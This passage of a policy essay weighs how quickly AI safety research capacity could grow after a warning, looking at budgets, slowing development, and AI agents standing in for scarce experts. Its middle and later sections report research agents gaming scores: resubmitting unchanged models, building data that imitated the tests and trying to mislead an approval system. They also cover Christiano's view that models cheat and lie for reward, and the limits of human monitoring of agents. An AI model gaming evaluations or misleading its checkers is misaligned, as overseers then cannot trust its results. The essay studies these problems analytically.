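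The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that managers can multiply spending overnight. If spending at the ordinary rate employs the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, spending at nine times that rate would employ about 9,900 at the same pay. The field grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that speed it would take six and a half years to reach 9,900. Much of an emergency budget would therefore go unspent or into higher pay.

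A warning may never come, so an early start may turn out to be unnecessary. In the example, the compressible part costs 3 units if the programme starts early and 9 if it starts after the warning. Starting early is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of needing the programme is more than one in three. Keeping skills and methods up to date adds to the cost of an early start, which raises that threshold. The threshold is lower if a warning might leave less than two years, because no budget would then be enough.

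### Reasons to expect a faster response

One objection is that people with related skills can learn AI safety quickly. A security engineer already knows how to isolate a computer, and Anthropic's surge suggests that such people become useful within weeks. The field may also be recruiting from too few places. Zurek wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders (people who recruit, train and connect others) outside the AI safety community. A reader replied that environmental, labour and health movements have tens of thousands of them.

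The objection is weaker for research. MATS's interviewees described research taste, the ability to recognize a promising question and judge how much work it needs, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. An experienced scientist from another field probably brings some of it, but may still need a year or two to learn which questions about AI are open. A beginner needs much longer, so an emergency budget should probably pay first for senior people who want to change fields.

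The list of organizations also leaves out many people who do safety research without calling it that. A professor who studies how to make machine learning systems resist attack, for example, may never have worked with a safety organization. If many of these researchers are senior and already run laboratories, the supply of mentors could be several times what one would estimate from the count of 1,100. Grants to them could pay for extra work within months, since they already have students, equipment and administrators. It is uncertain how much of this work would address the most serious dangers, especially where the research needs access to unreleased models.

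Early work may also aim at the wrong problem. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people working decades ahead of a danger cannot see clearly which problems will matter, which favours doing research on specific risks later. But early work can also set a field's direction before it becomes hard to change, improve people's skills, and attract others who will work later. Some research also needs an early start because it has many stages that must be done in order. Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks after that.

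That decade is over, but his distinction is still useful for deciding what to buy before a warning. Suppose an evaluation method loses half its value each year, while a senior researcher's skill loses a tenth of its value. After two years, the method retains 25 percent of its value and the skill retains 81 percent. A funder who starts early should therefore put most of the money into people, working relations and general security. Evaluators should still build methods early, mainly to learn how to build the next ones, but a government should not expect to store tests for use in an emergency.

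### Slowing AI development

Slower AI development would give safety programmes more calendar time, which money cannot do. If developers advanced at 60 percent of their ordinary pace, three years of progress would take five, and the example programme would need no extra spending. At 75 percent, the programme would have four years and would need to spend at 2.25 times the ordinary rate instead of nine times. New models would also make evaluation methods obsolete less often.

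AI progress has recently sped up. A METR investigation at Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A planner who expected to have five years at the earlier pace would have two and a half years at double that pace. At triple the pace, the planner would have 20 months, which is shorter than the fixed part of the programme.

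In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He considered this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic put it into practice in an October agreement with METR. He also wanted companies to coordinate their speed and governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic had already distinguished between pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, and pacing across the industry. Only industry-wide pacing does much to lengthen the time available, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

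Trump dismissed the call and said "negative forces" were behind such concerns, Hindustan Times reports. Jay Clayton, the head of his new task force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". They argue that a rival, above all China, would also use the time. That is a strong objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but a weaker one to a verifiable agreement that includes China.

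The ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk* discussed other objections, including that an 18-month pause would delay cancer treatments and that product liability law might control the risks instead. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argued there that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes an agreed speed hard to enforce. In November OpenAI suggested a measure based on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. This measure would miss improvements from later training or better tools.

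Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also criticizes the choice of METR as inspector, arguing that it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that the company cannot withdraw. METR takes no money from the leading AI companies, and Anthropic has since given up the right to block its reports, but neither fact gives METR more staff or ends its dependence on Anthropic's consent.

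A shortage of evaluators could quickly become a problem. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord in September that provides for independent evaluation. If each wanted six METR researchers, METR would need 36, one more than its entire staff in August. Accounting firms and other nonprofits could supply some of the inspectors, and Anthropic is already working with the consulting company Accenture. These inspectors would still have to learn what to look for, and a slowdown that depends on verification could not begin in earnest until enough of them were trained.

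A slowdown would help some kinds of safety research more than others. Work on theory, training and security could continue at full speed, with more time before the next generation of models. Experiments that need a more capable model would have to wait for it, as they do now. Safety research would still need money during a slowdown, to pay mentors and fund places for trainees. If funders spent less because the pace was slower, the added years would produce little additional capacity.

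## Whether AI systems could replace the missing experts

Dierickx and Cool describe one way for late starters to compete without an asset they cannot build in time, which is to find a different asset that does the same job. Their example is the market for low- and medium-volume copiers, where Xerox had an extensive service network. Instead of trying to match it, Canon used its research ability to "design service out of the product". Customers then needed less service, and part of Xerox's network lost its value.

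AI safety is short of senior researchers and evaluators, who take years to train. If AI agents could do their work, a government could rent computing power after a warning instead of waiting for people to learn.

The comparison with Canon is imperfect because Canon developed its substitute from its own research know-how, whereas AI companies have already built a substitute and rent it out. Canon also reduced how much service customers needed, while AI agents would do the researchers' work without reducing it. A closer parallel would be AI systems designed to be easy for people to check, which would need fewer evaluators.

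### Workers who need no training

A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the previous copy had learned. Trammell points out that copies can also share code and experiment records without years of education or onboarding. In the rule for adding people to a late project, kR > r(k + u) + L, the ramp-up r therefore falls almost to zero, which leaves kR > L. Extra agents then help unless redividing and testing the work takes more labour than they add, so Brooks's law mostly stops applying.

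Agents also take over some of the teaching. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped the sessions, which the company links to the growing use of coding agents. Newcomers who can ask an agent should need less of their senior colleagues' time.

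Agents are also much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that one of their research agents cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, $10 million would buy about 33 years of human work or 1,250 years of agent work. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors that run the experiments. More importantly, an hour of an agent's work can replace an hour of a researcher's only if the agent can do the same research.

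### Problems with a score

Chen and colleagues tested this on ten ways AI models misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, or obeying a disguised harmful request. For each problem they chose three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model that showed the problem. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it down, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

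The score combined the benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40 percent of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an automated audit, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better on almost every problem.

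Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for that long cost about $128 at $4 an hour each, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a score and try again. The scoring rule makes that a serious handicap. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so part of it is luck. If human and agent ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four (roughly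 the number of human ideas per problem) about 1. Still, making 150 attempts in two days is an advantage, even if no single attempt is better than a person's.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people still had to supply the ideas. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own. For problems of this kind, senior researchers' ideas may no longer be the scarce input. But people had chosen the problems and benchmarks. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

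The study's final experiment came closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

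In an earlier attempt, nine Claude agents did far better than human researchers on a safety problem in small models, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement on a Claude model that Anthropic had in use. This account comes from gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97 PGR in Lab, Fail on Production Models* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder.

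### Problems without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody could score the answer automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two then-unpublished AI papers. They gave each question to an agent running on the model, with six days, $3,000 of model access, and processors for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

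The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the design of the studies, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

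Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have saved the papers. The agents did not recognize when a problem was adequately solved or when to start again. They lacked something that seems close to the research taste that MATS's interviewees described.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them, so their result describes what AI systems could do in mid-2026 and does not set a lasting limit.

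AI can therefore already replace some researchers where a reliable test exists. After a warning, a government could quickly expand work on known faults if someone had already built the tests. It could not yet expect AI agents to work out what to test for when the danger is new.

### What the companies report

AI companies report that their systems already do much of their research, though the companies made these measurements themselves. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a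 person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

Later that month Anthropic published an index that uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The share had been less than 1 percent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

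Such figures describe who does the work, and research may speed up by much less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, and in all of them it more than doubled. He assumed the code was as good as before, and others at METR disagree with him. In its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

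The estimates differ because nobody knows how strongly research output depends on the amount of code. Suppose that output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power c, with everything else unchanged. Eight times as much code then doubles output if c is one third, but raises it by only about half if c is one fifth.

Staff surveys also do not settle whether AI systems could replace the missing experts. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

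Experts also seem to get more out of agents than beginners do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew the subject better. MATS's interviewees thought senior engineers use AI tools better. To that extent, AI labour complements expertise, which makes the few existing experts more valuable and the shortage of them more harmful.

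### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Programmers normally have a colleague review each change to a program before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies these reviews at a company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. Changes per developer rose to about 1.8 times the earlier level, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes written with AI also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval, although they may have been more complicated.

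So the company kept up mostly by letting work skip human review. This did not obviously lower quality. The number of changes that developers later had to reverse rose only 1.4-fold, less than the total number of changes did, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

Software firms disagree about how much human review code needs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to higher productivity and another that wants an accountable person at every step. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

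Anthropic has met the same bottleneck and describes it as a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast as people would, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would make it only five times as fast. If people also have to spend a tenth of the original working time checking what the agents produce, the maximum falls to 3.3 times.

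In safety research, the people best able to check AI systems' work are the senior researchers who also train newcomers. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and a researcher checking one a day would need more than six years to get through them. The study relied instead on automatic scores and on AI systems that read the code. It also required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result. Kirgis and colleagues had no automatic score and could study only two papers, because experts needed days to judge the results.

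Anthropic faces the same scarcity in supervising its own agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and that people look at around 50 of the most serious cases, or one for every 2,000 records flagged. AI labour therefore relieves senior researchers of some teaching but gives them much more to check.

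### Many copies of one researcher

The ceiling on useful research effort in Trammell's model also applies to AI agents. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise this ceiling in one large jump, because agents are easier to coordinate. In the earlier example of a field of 500 researchers, a ceiling of 1,000 meant that hiring could make progress at most 1.6 times as fast. If agents raised the ceiling to a hypothetical 5,000, progress could be five times as fast. Agents beyond that number would add nothing until somebody found better ways to organize them.

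Some of these methods are simple. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read each other's results, the share of the gap closed on one problem fell from 23 to 17 percent. Removing the shared survey of earlier research lowered it from 29 to 21 percent. These were single runs, so they only suggest that part of a group's organizational capability can consist of files, which others can copy in seconds. A team of people loses much of its capability when it breaks up, as Brooks saw when companies moved projects between laboratories.

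Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. For judgements, a standard formula gives the size of the loss. If N reviewers make errors that have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their opinions is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

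N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions from 10 reviewers | Independent opinions from 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand AI reviewers are hardly better than two independent ones. The actual correlation in safety research is unknown, but 98 percent of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents devised to reduce models' tendency to agree with users took the same basic approach. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human ones, because models are far easier to alter than brains.

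Some steps also take calendar time, whoever does them. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods on a problem in two days, or 30 per agent, because each training run lasted half an hour. If each run had taken a week, 30 in a row would have taken about seven months, however many processors were available. Chen and colleagues expect the length of runs to matter, since some failures may appear only when a model works for days. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

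Agents can still shorten the parts of a chain that consist of thinking and programming. In the earlier test of whether a new training method makes a model more honest, the longest chain took eight months. If agents analysed the results in a day, it would take about six months, all of them spent on the training and the test run.

### Whether people can rely on the results

An AI system that does safety research may have the faults it is supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In some, it built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and judged the suspected cases, so as a judge it may have missed what it would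 also miss as a researcher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could mislead people even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They think some research tasks have no clear standard of success and that human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For example, researchers have to decide what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one, and combine many studies into a single estimate of whether a new model is safe.

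Combining studies is harder when they share assumptions. Suppose 20 studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are wrong is negligible. If all 20 rely on a single assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is still one in ten. Agents could turn these 20 studies into 2,000 within weeks, which would look much more convincing, but if the new studies relied on the same assumption, they would not reduce that chance.

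Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to find AI errors harder to spot than human ones, because training an AI system to please human reviewers removes the errors they notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model detect the test. Scientists in other fields correct errors over time, but an error in AI safety research might be discovered only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

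They do not estimate how often this would happen, and human safety research has some of the same weaknesses. A government with three years left would also have to compare automated research with the much smaller amount people could do alone. The argument is therefore a better reason to limit what agents decide than to avoid using them. Agents could still write code, run experiments and search for known faults while people judge what the results mean, although that judgement needs scarce experts.

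In 2019 Christiano was fairly hopeful about solving safety problems in advance, but he was more pessimistic in the Hinton Lectures in autumn 2026. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He expects AI to speed up AI research greatly within a year or two, and thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

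### Computing power after a warning

A company can reassign computing power much faster than it can reassign people. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and within a week the number of processors assigned to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. A company told to do more safety research could presumably redirect processors just as quickly. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work received about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. The company considers this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Doubling the safety share would take only about another 6 percent of the total from other research.

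Renting AI agents should also raise researchers' pay less than a hiring surge would, which weakens the effect Goolsbee described. Safety groups would instead compete with AI companies for processors, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other limits on research ease.

AI labour does much less for the stocks that depend on relations between people. A new institute that rents 10,000 agents does not give an AI company any more reason to trust it with unreleased models, and the company may not want to give outside agents any access to them. Officials would still have to understand the results well enough to decide whether a company may release a model.

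Developers can use the same labour to make AI more capable. If this doubled the pace of AI progress, agents would have to do the compressible work of the five-year programme six times as fast just to finish on time.

The newest agents may also be unavailable when a government needs them most. After discovering the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used, and training fell sharply while its teams adapted to new restrictions. A safety programme that depended on the newest models could face a similar interruption, or have to use older models that people trust more. It could prepare by trying those older models on safety tasks while experienced researchers still have time to check every result.
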